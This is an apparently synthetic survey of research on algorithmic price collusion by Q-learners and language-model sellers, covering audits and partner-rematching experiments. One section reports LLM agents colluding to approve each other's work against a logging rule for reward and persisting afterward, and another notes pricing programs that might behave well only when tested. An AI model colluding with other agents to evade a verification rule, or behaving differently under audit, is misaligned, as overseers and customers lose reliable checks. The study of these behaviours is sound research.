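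The audit is most clearly useful for a mixed pair, in which one seller was trained against tit-for-tat and the other against the cheater. Both charge twice their cost. When the first seller cuts its price, the second matches the cut in full, and the first loses money by cutting. The first seller doesn't respond to a cut by the second, so that cut is profitable. The audit therefore shows that only the second seller is enforcing the high price, which could not be learned from their usual prices.

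Forcing one seller to raise its price can show whether a rival that responds to price cuts is punishing them or copying them. The cheater-trained sellers copied a 10% rise as fully as a cut, so they follow their rival's last price in either direction. Epivent and Lambin found that the Q-learners of the original experiment instead punished price rises as well as cuts. Calvano and colleagues still count this as genuine collusion, because the classic threat of permanent punishment also applies to any departure from the agreed price. However, they find it puzzling that programs learn this behavior by trial and error.

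### Why the price war was so hard to learn

The models trained against the cheater almost never tried a price war, so training had few chances to reward one. In Tran and Yu's nine runs, the model started a price war between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating. Untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters did so in at most 1.5% of their responses.

When Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's answers with a price war, and credited the model as if it had chosen that answer itself, it learned to wage price wars in all four runs. But in three of those runs, copies of the model did so only in situations like those in training, such as after a cut from the monopoly price or early in a session. Q-learners, which try every price at random, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed about 30 times as much experience.

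### Prompted sellers and traders

Tran and Yu also audited language models that had no training on the market. Of nine prompted sellers, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, against a baseline of 0.37, but not when told that only the current round counted. Yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the Nash level. The results were also too noisy to show whether a rival lost money by undercutting it, so they establish an unusually strong response but not full enforcement.

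Two kinds of indirect evidence proved unreliable. A positive correlation between a seller's price and its rival's previous price can look like punishment, but gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, showed this correlation even when told to care only about the current round. The models' written responses were also unreliable evidence. GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Open models did so in up to 16% of theirs, but none of them retaliated.

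The audit's other market is a simulated financial exchange much like the one Dou and colleagues studied, where informed traders earn more as a group if they all trade less. Random orders from other traders partly hide what the informed traders know.

The patient Q-learners in this market went 86% of the way from competition to the cartel outcome, yet none reacted when another traded more, and trading more was profitable. Q-learners that cared only about the current round traded even less, which a threat of later punishment cannot explain. Tran and Yu attribute this restraint to the bias described earlier, in which learners abandon large orders after bad luck, and it disappeared when the programs updated all their estimates at once. With very little random trading, the Q-learners did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable.

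No prompted trader punished unless told to. Some still looked like a cartel because they did not adjust their orders to the amount of random trading. Pairs of Qwen3-8B ordered roughly 0.8 to 0.9 times the asset's value in every market, yet on an index where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, they scored −5.10 when random trading was light and 1.37 when it was heavy.

### The regret audit

Forcing a price cut requires access to the sellers' programs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) instead proposes an audit that uses the data a program records while in use. The audit tests whether the seller could have earned more against the prices its rivals actually charged.

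The auditor considers each price the seller used and looks for the best replacement. If $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $u_t(p)$ the profit that a price $p$ would have earned in that round, and $\sigma$ a rule that assigns a replacement to each price, the seller's calibrated regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\max_{\sigma}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\sigma(p_t)) - u_t(p_t)\big].$$

If both firms in the standard duopoly always charge the Nash price, neither has any regret. If both always charge 1.81, either could have earned 0.039 more per round, about 12% of its profit, by charging 1.62 instead. A seller passes the test if its regret is low enough, and a competent learner's regret should approach zero over time.

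The audit replaces each price separately because a seller with private information could otherwise hide collusion. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, a seller recognises buyers who value neither firm's product above 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price used in every round would have earned it more, but it would have earned more by charging 0.60 in the rounds when it charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the single-price standard can fail even without private information, because one seller can steer a common type of learner towards high prices that benefit both.

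### High prices without threats

The regret audit holds rivals' prices fixed, so it leaves out any punishment that a price cut would have provoked. It can therefore flag a high price whether or not a threat supports it. The two pairs that charge twice their cost would each have a regret of about 0.10, although only one pair enforces that price. Two Q-learners with coupled estimates would also fail the audit while they both charged the high price.

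Hartline and colleagues admit that a seller may fail the audit without having colluded, but argue that the standard is fair because known algorithms can meet it regardless of what other sellers do. Failing therefore means that a seller has not met a standard of competitive pricing, which is a broader finding than tacit collusion.

Their own survey of the law includes a serious objection from a 1988 case, in which Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. The regret audit comes close to requiring this. In the example of a slow firm and a fast one, the slow firm charges 1.64 because it knows that its rival will follow any cut within the hour. If the rival's price had stayed at 1.55, the slow firm could have earned about 0.02 more by charging 1.50. The audit would count this as regret even though neither firm had threatened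 the other.

### The data behind a regret score

A record of sales does not show what an unused price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues therefore require, for each round, the price, the quantity sold, and the probability that the program would choose each possible price. The auditor does not need the source code or the rivals' prices.

Suppose a program charges 1.62 in 2% of rounds. The auditor multiplies its sales in those rounds by 50 and counts zero for that price in all other rounds. This estimate is correct on average, but very noisy for prices the program rarely uses. So the program must give every price some minimum chance in every round. With 15 prices and a minimum of 1%, it would have to choose at random 15% of the time. Hartline and colleagues show how to add such random choices to any good program at a limited cost in profit.

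The amount of data that guarantees an accurate result is

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\epsilon}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^{2},$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest of them, $\underline\pi$ the minimum chance of each, $\epsilon$ the margin of error and $1-\alpha$ the confidence level. To distinguish a regret of 0.039 from zero, a margin of 0.02 seems reasonable. With 15 prices of up to 2, a minimum chance of 1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 400 billion rounds. This is a worst-case guarantee and an actual audit might need far fewer, but the theory does not say how many.

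Hartline and colleagues relax these requirements in the 2025 paper. A seller no longer has to try every price. For each untried price, the auditor assumes the outcome consistent with the data that would make the seller's regret highest. If sales never rise with price, for instance, a seller that tried 1.60 but not 1.70 could not have sold more at 1.70 than at 1.60. The seller passes if its regret is low even on these pessimistic assumptions. If a program changes its behaviour slowly, an auditor can also estimate its price probabilities from how often it used each price over a period.

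Neither version can fully overcome uncertainty about costs. The auditor uses whichever cost within a permitted range makes the seller's regret smallest. Two firms that charge 1.81 at a true cost of 1 would look perfectly competitive if the auditor accepted a cost of 1.39. If it accepted a cost of 1.53, even the monopoly price would pass. In the 2025 paper's simulations, Q-learners with high prices failed when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely but passed when the permitted range was wide. The paper recommends that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in the market concerned.

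Passing therefore shows only that, at some permitted cost, the seller's prices in this run were close to the best reply to the market. The same program could fail in another run. The audit also has to cover every seller. In the earlier example of a learner and an optimizer, the learner can pass while buyers pay far more than the competitive price. The optimizer would fail, because it could have earned much more by always charging slightly less than the learner.

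### Errors and access

| Method | What the tester needs | What it can wrongly treat as enforcement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit or price index | Prices, costs and demand | Mistakes, fixed rules, deterred sellers | Enforcement during a price war |
| Correlation with the rival's last price | Price records | Ordinary best responses | Enforcers whose prices never change |
| Forced cut without a baseline | Programs that the tester can run | Ordinary best responses | Punishment reserved for larger or repeated cuts |
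| Tran and Yu's audit | Programs and a market that the tester can copy | Borderline results that a repeat test may reverse | Punishment reserved for larger or repeated cuts, or set off by noisy signals |
| Regret audit | Prices, sales, price probabilities and a range of costs | Any pricing mistake; too little exploration | Sellers that act as if their costs were higher, or ignore information that would lower their prices |

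Noisy signals can hide punishment from a test that forces one trader to deviate. Tran and Yu told some traders to punish whenever total orders looked suspiciously large, but found no clear response to a forced deviation. Random orders had set off the punishment so often that one trader's cheating made little difference.

The result of a forced-cut test also holds only for the program as the tester ran it. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompt, most of their trained sellers adopted that price and gave up the one they had learned. To test a program that cannot be copied, a tester would need a replica of its market, or would have to force cuts in some real markets and compare them with similar markets without forced cuts, which would give less precise results.

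Hartline and colleagues have a related worry that a pricing program tested on simulated inputs could behave well only during the test, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Their audit uses records from real trading instead, which avoids this problem provided that the seller has logged its price probabilities honestly.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by using regret to find sellers whose prices are not best replies, then forcing price cuts in copies of their programs to find out why.

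## Experiments that keep, shuffle or replace an agent's partner

Researchers use the tests described so far to find out why trained sellers charge high prices. They can also change whom an agent meets, during or after training. If that changes prices, a platform that decides which sellers face each other could influence prices without access to any seller's software.

### Four sellers in sixteen markets

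Arslan and colleagues know of no earlier study of algorithmic pricing that randomised who faces whom. In their experiment, four agents, A to D, each competed as a seller against its partner in sixteen copies of the standard duopoly at once. In half of the runs, A always faced B and C always faced D. In the other half, the experimenters re-paired the agents at random about every 50 rounds.

The experimenters also varied whether an agent could see its rival's past prices and whether it could send a short message each round. They ran each of the eight combinations of the three choices five times, for a total of 40 runs of 8,000 rounds each.

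The researchers deposited their hypotheses, statistical tests and code in a public registry before the first of these runs. Results of those tests count as registered. Other results are post hoc if the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data, and exploratory if they come from work outside the registered tests. The researchers did write down predictions for most of these exploratory experiments before running them. The registration is still under embargo, so outsiders have to rely on the paper's list of departures from the plan.

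Each of these hybrid agents combined a small language model with a Q-learner's table. Both parts scored every possible price, and except when exploring at random, the agent favoured the price with the highest total. The table's top-scoring price led its other prices by at least 16.5 points, while the language model could change the gap between two prices by at most 11. The table therefore determined the price, and the main results are about Q-learners. The messages also made no visible difference. In a check on one set of runs, the agents wrote the same sentence regardless of market conditions.

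### What a persistent partner did to prices

In the main registered test, agents that kept the same rival had a profit index 0.27 higher, averaged over training, than agents that were re-paired (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35). The difference was positive in all twenty pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agents kept their rival. In a post hoc analysis, the difference in prices was about 0.08, or 17% of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

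The effect developed differently depending on what the agents could see, though this split is post hoc. The figures in this table are profit indices.

| | Same rival, average over training | Re-paired, average over training | Difference | Difference at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's price visible | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.15 (−0.13 to 0.46) |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) |

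All agents started with an index of 0.39 because their initial tables were based on a rival that picks prices at random. When prices were hidden, agents that kept the same rival rose above this level, while re-paired agents fell below it. Rematching therefore made sellers more competitive, which explains part of the effect.

When prices were visible, re-pairing agents seems to have slowed the rise in prices without keeping them permanently lower. In exploratory runs of a million rounds without messages, the agents' tables reached an index of 0.79 with rematching and 0.86 without it. When prices were hidden, re-paired agents ended at 0.06, near the Nash level, while those that kept the same rival reached 0.65.

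A plausible theoretical explanation for this pattern is that re-pairing sellers every 50 rounds is far too rare to undermine a threat of punishment, so sellers that can see price cuts may still learn to deter them. Sellers that cannot see cuts have to reach high prices some other way, which rematching seems to prevent. But hiding prices also gives each agent a smaller table to learn, so the two rows of results differ in more than what the agents could punish.

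### The net enforcement score

To find out whether a persistent partner also led to punishment, Arslan and colleagues paused training at eight points and forced one agent to price four steps below its rival, a gap of about 0.09. They compared the rival's prices over the next 25 rounds with its prices in an undisturbed copy of the market, and then subtracted the best-response baseline. If $p_h$ is the rival's price $h$ rounds after the cut, $b_h$ the price that a seller maximising only current profit would charge in its place, and a prime marks the undisturbed copy, the net enforcement score is

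$$E_{\text{net}} = \sum_{h=1}^{25}\big[(p'_h - p_h) - (b'_h - b_h)\big],$$

measured in price steps. Suppose the rival drops its price by four steps in the first round and two in the second, and then returns to normal. Its total response is 6. If an ordinary competitor would have dropped by one step in each of those rounds, the net score is 4. A rival that follows the best response late or gradually scores about zero, because only the total counts.

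Correcting for ordinary competition changes the results a great deal. With visible prices, no messages and a persistent rival, the average response was 6.99, and ordinary competition accounts for 48% of it. With messages and rematching, the correction reduced the response from 5.16 to −2.04.

The registered test of enforcement was inconclusive. When the baseline reacted to the last price, a persistent partner raised the score by 1.48 (interval −1.50 to 4.75). When the baseline reacted to the average of the last five prices, the increase was 1.36. Arslan and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference of 4 would matter, and the data neither establish nor rule out a difference that large. They had also estimated that the test had only about an even chance of detecting it.

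Another problem was that the agents' tables sorted prices into four broad bands. In 43% of the tests with visible prices, the forced cut stayed within one band, so the rival could not detect it. This happened more often to agents with persistent partners, which biases the comparison against finding enforcement among them. A post hoc adjustment for this raises the estimate only to 1.72. The score was also hard to reproduce. When the experimenters repeated two visible-price runs on another machine with different random draws, one score went from 0.44 to −2.78, although the profit indices changed by less than 0.04.

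### High prices without any possible punishment

The results with hidden prices do not depend on this score, because those agents could not detect a price cut and so could not punish one. Yet in a post hoc comparison, agents that kept the same rival settled at an average price of 1.66, compared with 1.58 for re-paired agents.

Most of these prices were mistakes by individual sellers, not tacit collusion, though customers pay more in either case. In a post hoc analysis, the forced cut raised the seller's profit at once and the rival did not react in 80% of the tests on persistent pairs with hidden prices. A regulator that looked only for punishment would find none, but the regret audit should flag most of these sellers because it looks for profitable price changes that they missed.

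### One rival or three

One of the most informative comparisons came from a programming error. In an exploratory experiment with plain Q-learners, Arslan and colleagues meant to give each agent one permanent rival, but their program drew separate permanent pairs in each of the sixteen markets, so each agent had about three. They recorded the error, ran the intended version too, and compared both with full rematching.

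One permanent rival raised the profit index by 0.23 (0.13 to 0.33), while three permanent rivals raised it by only 0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17). All of these pairings lasted for the whole run, so the higher prices seem to come from facing a single rival rather than from the length of the pairing. However, the interval for three permanent rivals is wide enough that they could still have some effect.

Even occasional rematching removed most of the effect. In 25 further sets of runs with hidden prices, the index was 0.54 when agents never changed rivals and 0.19 when the experimenters re-paired them at every opportunity. Re-pairing them at one opportunity in four, or about every 200 rounds, still lowered it to 0.20. A platform might therefore not need to reshuffle sellers often. But in these runs, which lasted 8,000 rounds, visible prices produced a similar drop, and the million-round results suggest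 that this drop would shrink with time.

### Was it coupling?

Spontaneous coupling could explain why learners that keep meeting charge higher prices even when they cannot punish each other. Arslan and colleagues settled on this explanation after seeing four of their five sets of runs, so they tested it in new experiments and analyses with predictions written in advance. All these tests are exploratory. The table shows the effect of a persistent rival on the profit index of plain Q-learners.

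| Change to the experiment | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, so re-pairing always returns the same rival | No effect | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.02) |
| Agents update their estimates for all prices every round | No effect, and prices near Nash | −0.04 (−0.07 to −0.01), but with an index of about 0.3 |
| Agents never explore less than 5% of the time | Smaller effect | 0.26 instead of 0.36; the intervals overlap |
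| Eight agents instead of four | At least as large an effect | 0.40 instead of 0.36; the intervals overlap |

The two-agent result is the clearest. It rules out the possibility that the interruptions from re-pairing were the cause, since they occurred here too. But it does not establish that coupling was the cause. A learner that faces several rivals might price against their average behaviour, which is more competitive than that of one familiar rival. That explanation also fits both the two-agent result and the comparison of one rival with three.

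Coupling should also make two partners' tables resemble each other. In the original agents, partners' tables became more alike than those of non-partners, mostly when prices were hidden, and rematching prevented this. But Arslan and colleagues found that plain Q-learners from separate runs, which had never met, also had somewhat similar tables. With hidden prices, this similarity made up about half of the resemblance between partners, so that half cannot be due to learning together.

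Seven of the fifteen predictions about how the effect works came out in the predicted direction, one partly did, four failed and three could not be scored. Arslan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is consistent with coupling but does not establish it. The basic effect is much better supported. Plain Q-learners showed it in all 25 further sets of runs, with an average difference of 0.31 (0.27 to 0.34).

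### Prompted models with one rival or several

The same team ran an exploratory version with prompted language models instead of table-based agents. Four copies of a model set prices for 500 rounds, each with a record of its last 30 rounds. Each copy either kept the same rival throughout or faced a randomly drawn one every round. The results table shows the average profit index over the last 100 rounds.

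| Model | Rival's price in the prompt? | Same rival | Re-paired | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | No | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | No | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, repeated | Yes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.97 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
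| OLMo 2 7B | No | 0.84 | 0.84 | −0.01 |

Removing the rival's price from the prompt clearly changed how one model family behaved and had no effect on two others. The Mistral models priced so close to the monopoly level that keeping the same rival could hardly have raised their profits. The 7B Qwen models that kept one rival earned only slightly more than sellers choosing at random, who would have an index of 0.38. Most of the difference between these models and the re-paired ones arose because the re-paired models priced far lower.

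Unlike the Q-learners with hidden prices, these models could in principle have punished a price cut, because demand had no random component and a model could have worked out its rival's price from its own sales. The results therefore cannot show whether high prices arose without the threat of punishment.

The 7B results show that part of the effect comes from the history the model reads. A re-paired model reads a history that mixes three rivals. When the experimenters showed it only its past rounds against its current rival, its index rose from 0.04 to 0.25, about halfway to the 0.48 of models with a single rival. Those rounds were also older, so the rise could come from separating the rivals or from using older information.

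### Trained sellers that meet a stranger

Unlike rematching, which changes what an agent learns, replacing its rival after training tests what it has already learned. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learners in the standard duopoly and then matched learners from separate sessions that differed only in their random draws. During training, the profit index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. With learning switched off, the new pairs earned about the Nash profit on average, and further play did not restore the high prices.

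A Q-learner's table depends heavily on the prices its rival used to charge, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. Suppose A has settled with B at 1.78 each, while C has settled with D at 1.82 each. When A meets C, A charges 1.78 and C charges 1.82. Each then looks up a combination of prices that it rarely saw once its own pair had settled, and the best price listed there may be left over from early exploration. That price leads to another unfamiliar combination. Eschenbaum and colleagues compared pairs that had settled at the same high price and found that their responses to other prices varied widely.

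*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the test with 1,024 trained pairs. Across 2,000 random matches between strangers, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The index was no higher for strangers whose original pairs had settled at the same price. These sellers might have kept a shared high price if they had started there, but the test averaged over all 225 possible pairs of starting prices, and the strangers' tables no longer led them back to that price.

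Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each trained learner with a scripted seller that charged a high price until the learner undercut it, and then charged the Nash price forever. Of 2,048 learners, 77% undercut this seller within four rounds and never returned to the high price.

High prices can return if the agents keep learning. Prices partly recovered in the original experiment by Calvano and colleagues, where new pairs started with a profit index of about 0.20. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that high prices largely returned without new exploration, but this took so many rounds that they doubt it would be feasible in a real market. Replacing a rival therefore keeps these learners' prices low only temporarily.

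Differences between the sellers can add to the disruption. When Eschenbaum and colleagues matched learners with rivals whose costs differed from those in training, the profit index fell by 72% on average. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) matched a trained Q-learner with a language model. Two patient language models reached stable high prices after 195 rounds on average, but the mixed pair never met the same standard in ten runs of 1,000 rounds, whether or not the Q-learner kept learning. These runs were short for a Q-learner, so they cannot show where the pair would eventually have settled.

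### Adaptation to one rival, or the shock of a new one?

In a registered swap test, Arslan and colleagues took agents that had always faced the same rival, switched off learning and exchanged the rivals, so that A met C and B met D. The profit index fell by 0.18 (0.08 to 0.28). The drop was 0.33 when prices were visible and 0.02 when they were hidden.

This could mean that the agents had adapted to one particular rival, or that any trained agent, even one that had learned with several rivals, does worse against a stranger. The same exchange had almost no effect on re-paired agents, but those agents had already met during training, so it did not test them against strangers.

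A fairer comparison matches both groups with strangers. In an exploratory test, the experimenters matched plain Q-learners with learners from other runs, with prices visible. Those that had trained with one rival lost 0.28, and those that had trained with several lost 0.18. The difference of 0.10 has an interval from −0.07 to 0.26, so it could be due to chance. If the estimates are right, most of the drop comes from meeting any stranger, and training with three rivals protects against it only partly.

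Profits survive a change of partner much better when learners ignore their rival. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let each learner see only its own last price, new pairs earned almost the same profits as the original ones. Some of these profits were high, mainly when costs were high. The swap test with hidden prices also produced only a small drop, since a program that does not observe its rival cannot react to a new one. These results suggest that hiding prices from sellers could backfire, because it removes punishment but may let high prices survive a change of rivals. Eschenbaum and colleagues instead think regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their programs so that high prices carry over.

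### Co-workers that waive a rule

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests whether language models also give up joint behaviour when a partner changes. The partners are co-workers that check each other's work in a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. The game has no prices, buyers or competing sellers.

In each episode, two agents called Alice and Bob each decide whether a short computer program contains a bug. They exchange two rounds of messages and then accept or reject each other's work. A rule allows them to accept only if they have received their partner's complete log, but each log is at least 2,000 characters long and a message can hold only 200. An agent that follows the rule must therefore always reject.

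The reward encourages the opposite, because an agent gets 10 points if its verdict matches the true quality of its partner's work, and another 10 if the partner's verdict matches the true quality of its own. If both have done their work correctly, each earns 20 points when both accept and nothing when both reject. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both accept, and treats collusion as established once this has happened twice.

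At that point, Cahyono saved the pair's full history. Each test resumed a copy of that history, usually for five more episodes, with one thing changed, so differences between tests should come from the change and not from how the behaviour began. There were 45 histories, 15 for each of three models, and 1,325 resumed or comparison runs. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

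| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| The reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| The reward stops and the agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Each acceptance without the log costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
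| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In pairs that never received a reward, the two agents never both accepted, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour but not to keep it going. One Gemini agent wrote "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn" and then accepted. Nine of the 45 pairs had begun with an explicit agreement to accept, and they also kept accepting.

### Replacing one agent, erasing memory and repairing the channel

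Cahyono replaced an agent by erasing its memory, so a newcomer took over under the same name. After the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted, so the pair never broke the rule together again. But the agent that kept its memory still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agent that it had a new partner made no difference.

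When one agent was replaced and the reward stayed in place, the behaviour often returned. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, this happened in 13 of 15 runs with one new agent and 4 of 15 with two. DeepSeek pairs did this in every run under both conditions, so keeping one agent could not increase the rate. When the newcomer was a different model, the behaviour returned in 69 of 90 runs.

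Removing past messages from the agents' memory ended joint acceptance for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% for Gemini and left it at 100% for DeepSeek. In a small exploratory test, five GPT-6-Luna pairs could remember only their last five episodes after the reward stopped. Joint acceptance faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory and had disappeared by the fourth episode. Remembering unrewarded episodes in which both had accepted was not enough to sustain it, which suggests the agents were not simply copying their latest choices.

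Cahyono also removed the cause by letting the agents send complete logs, then planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, compared with none when both agents had lost their memory. Unlike in the other tests, accepting correct work was within the rules. The result shows that the agents used the evidence once they could get it and had not become willing to approve work regardless of its quality.

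The agents do not seem to have developed a wider loyalty to each other either. In an exploratory test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log. The partner would lose 10 points if the agent truthfully answered "no". None of the 60 answers covered for the partner.

These results come from one game and from pairs that began breaking the rule within ten episodes, so they may overstate how persistent the behaviour is. In a pilot with GPT-6-Luna on database questions, both agents again kept accepting when the reward stopped without notice, but once they knew it had stopped, they both accepted in only 1 of 25 episodes.

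### Two market pilots

Cahyono also tried the method in the standard duopoly with GPT-6-Luna. Three of five markets reached stable high prices within 30 rounds. When neither seller was replaced, both kept their prices between a floor halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price and a ceiling 20% above the monopoly price for the next ten rounds. After a replacement, both prices were in that range in only 9 of 30 rounds. The newcomers had started near the maximum allowed price, above the monopoly price, so replacing a seller raised prices instead of restoring competition.

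The second pilot was an auction with five buyers and five sellers. Prices did not change at all after the sellers lost their memory, because the sellers could copy past prices from the public trading record. Each seller had only one item to sell per round, so none could gain by undercutting the others. Neither pilot can show whether language models that have colluded on price would keep colluding with a new rival.

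### Where each kind of agent stores the behaviour

A Q-learner stores its behaviour in its Q-table. When its rival is replaced, the learner must rely on entries it has hardly tested, so the high price can collapse even though nothing in the table has been erased. A prompted language model stores its behaviour in the text it reads. Changing its partner leaves that text intact, including any lessons that apply to every partner, such as "a summary is good enough".

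Cahyono uses this contrast to explain why the language models kept their behaviour when the Q-learners did not. But the two tasks also differ, because an agent can accept a summary from anyone, while a high price is profitable only if the rival charges one too. And Q-learners that see only their own past price do keep their behaviour when they meet a new rival. The results may therefore depend less on the kind of agent than on whether it responds to what its partner does.

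## Experiments with language models as sellers

Prompted language models can set sensible prices within a few rounds, so they avoid the main objection to the Q-learning experiments, which is that learning takes too long. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that two sellers run by such models reach supracompetitive prices within 300 rounds. Later studies test whether this still happens when the sellers run different models, pursue different goals or see different data.

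### Two sellers run by GPT-4

Fish and colleagues placed two copies of GPT-4 in the standard duopoly. Each seller could see its rival's past prices but did not know how demand depends on price. The instructions did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the rival was a computer program.

The researchers chose GPT-4 because it could price well on its own. As the only seller in a market, it found the monopoly price in all three runs. None of the four other models they tried found it in any run. One of them, Claude 2.1, refused to continue in two of its three runs, and in one refusal it wrote that its advice could manipulate prices.

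A lone GPT-4 seller that wrote notes to itself, with one file for plans and one for insights, reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs. When the researchers erased both files after every round, it did so in 6 of 12. Erasing just one file made almost no difference.

### A few words in the prompt

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the seller to explore. The first, here called the profit prompt, repeated that the seller "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the sales prompt, allowed risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

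The experiment ran 21 markets with each prompt, and the results are averages over the last 50 rounds. With the sales prompt, the average price was 1.69, against a Nash price of 1.47, and the profit index works out at about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

Fresh copies of GPT-4, asked whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, answered yes 20 times out of 20 with each prompt. The extra sentence in the sales prompt therefore told the model nothing new, but it seems to have changed what the model focused on.

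Telling the sellers to prefer earlier profits did not lower prices either. In 12 runs with a sales prompt that included this instruction, the average price was again 1.69. A seller can prefer earlier profits and still be patient enough for the threat of a price war to deter it from cutting prices, so this result is not very surprising. The instruction also made the sellers express concern about price wars in their plans 1.8 times as often as they did with the original sales prompt.

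Wording had a similar effect in auctions where two bidders valued an item equally and the higher bidder paid its own bid. Competing bidders should both bid the full value and earn nothing. A reminder that lower bids mean lower payments led GPT-4 bidders to bid well below the value and earn an average of 11.5% of it per round. With a reminder that higher bids win more often, they earned 0.6%.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price over 21 runs was 1.79. If both sellers had always charged this price, each would have earned about 0.32 per potential buyer, a profit index of 0.89. They earned only 0.27, an index of 0.43, so their prices must often have been too high, too low or different from each other. Tran and Yu's audit found no clear gain over the Nash profit with this model.

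### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues searched the GPT-4 sellers' written plans to find out why prices stayed high. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Sellers with the profit prompt wrote about 60% of these 221.

A model's notes may not reflect what determines its price, so the researchers edited them. They returned to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced a seller's plans with one sentence warning against price wars, erased its insights and asked it for a price. On average, it charged 0.039 more than in the original run. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Both edits erased the insights, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

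This is good evidence that the notes influence the price, but weaker evidence that fear of price wars explains the original high prices, because the researchers added warnings to the notes instead of removing them. Only about one sentence in 370 originally mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues argue that the profit prompt may make a seller wary of price wars even when the seller does not write about them, since adding a warning raised prices by only 0.020 with that prompt, compared with 0.058 with the sales prompt.

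Fish and colleagues also interpret the sellers' prices as a pattern of rewards and punishments, because each seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous one. But the response was small. With the profit prompt, a seller's next price was about 0.01 lower if its rival's price was 0.10 lower. By their estimates, this response would grow to about 0.02 if the rival stayed at the lower price. A seller that cared only about current profit would lower its price by 0.03 to 0.04, so the pattern does not show punishment beyond ordinary competition. Tran and Yu's audit likewise found little punishment by prompted models. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. Their results support a claim of collusion in this broad sense much better than in the strict sense, which requires rewards and punishments.

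### Sellers with different goals or data

Competing firms are unlikely to give their software the same goals and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues introduced such differences one at a time. Their sellers ran an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and shortsighted sellers a discount factor of 0. The researchers ran each condition ten times, then repeated the main ones five times each with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The profit indices in the table, which are not from the paper, show what two sellers would earn if both charged the average price.

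| Two sellers | DeepSeek: average price | Above Nash | Implied profit index | GPT-5-mini: average price | Above Nash | Implied profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 | 2.31 | 57% | 0.14 |
| One patient, one shortsighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 | 2.00 | 36% | 0.96 |
| One cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 | 2.09 | 42% | 0.83 |
| Both shortsighted | 1.47 | 0% | 0.00 | 1.05 | −29% | −1.75 |

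Differences between the sellers lowered prices with both models, which is why Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile. With GPT-5-mini, however, it is hard to describe the lower prices as a cartel breaking down. The two patient sellers had priced so far above the monopoly price of 1.925 that they would earn little more than by competing. Making the sellers less alike brought prices closer to the monopoly level, so customers paid less but the sellers probably earned more.

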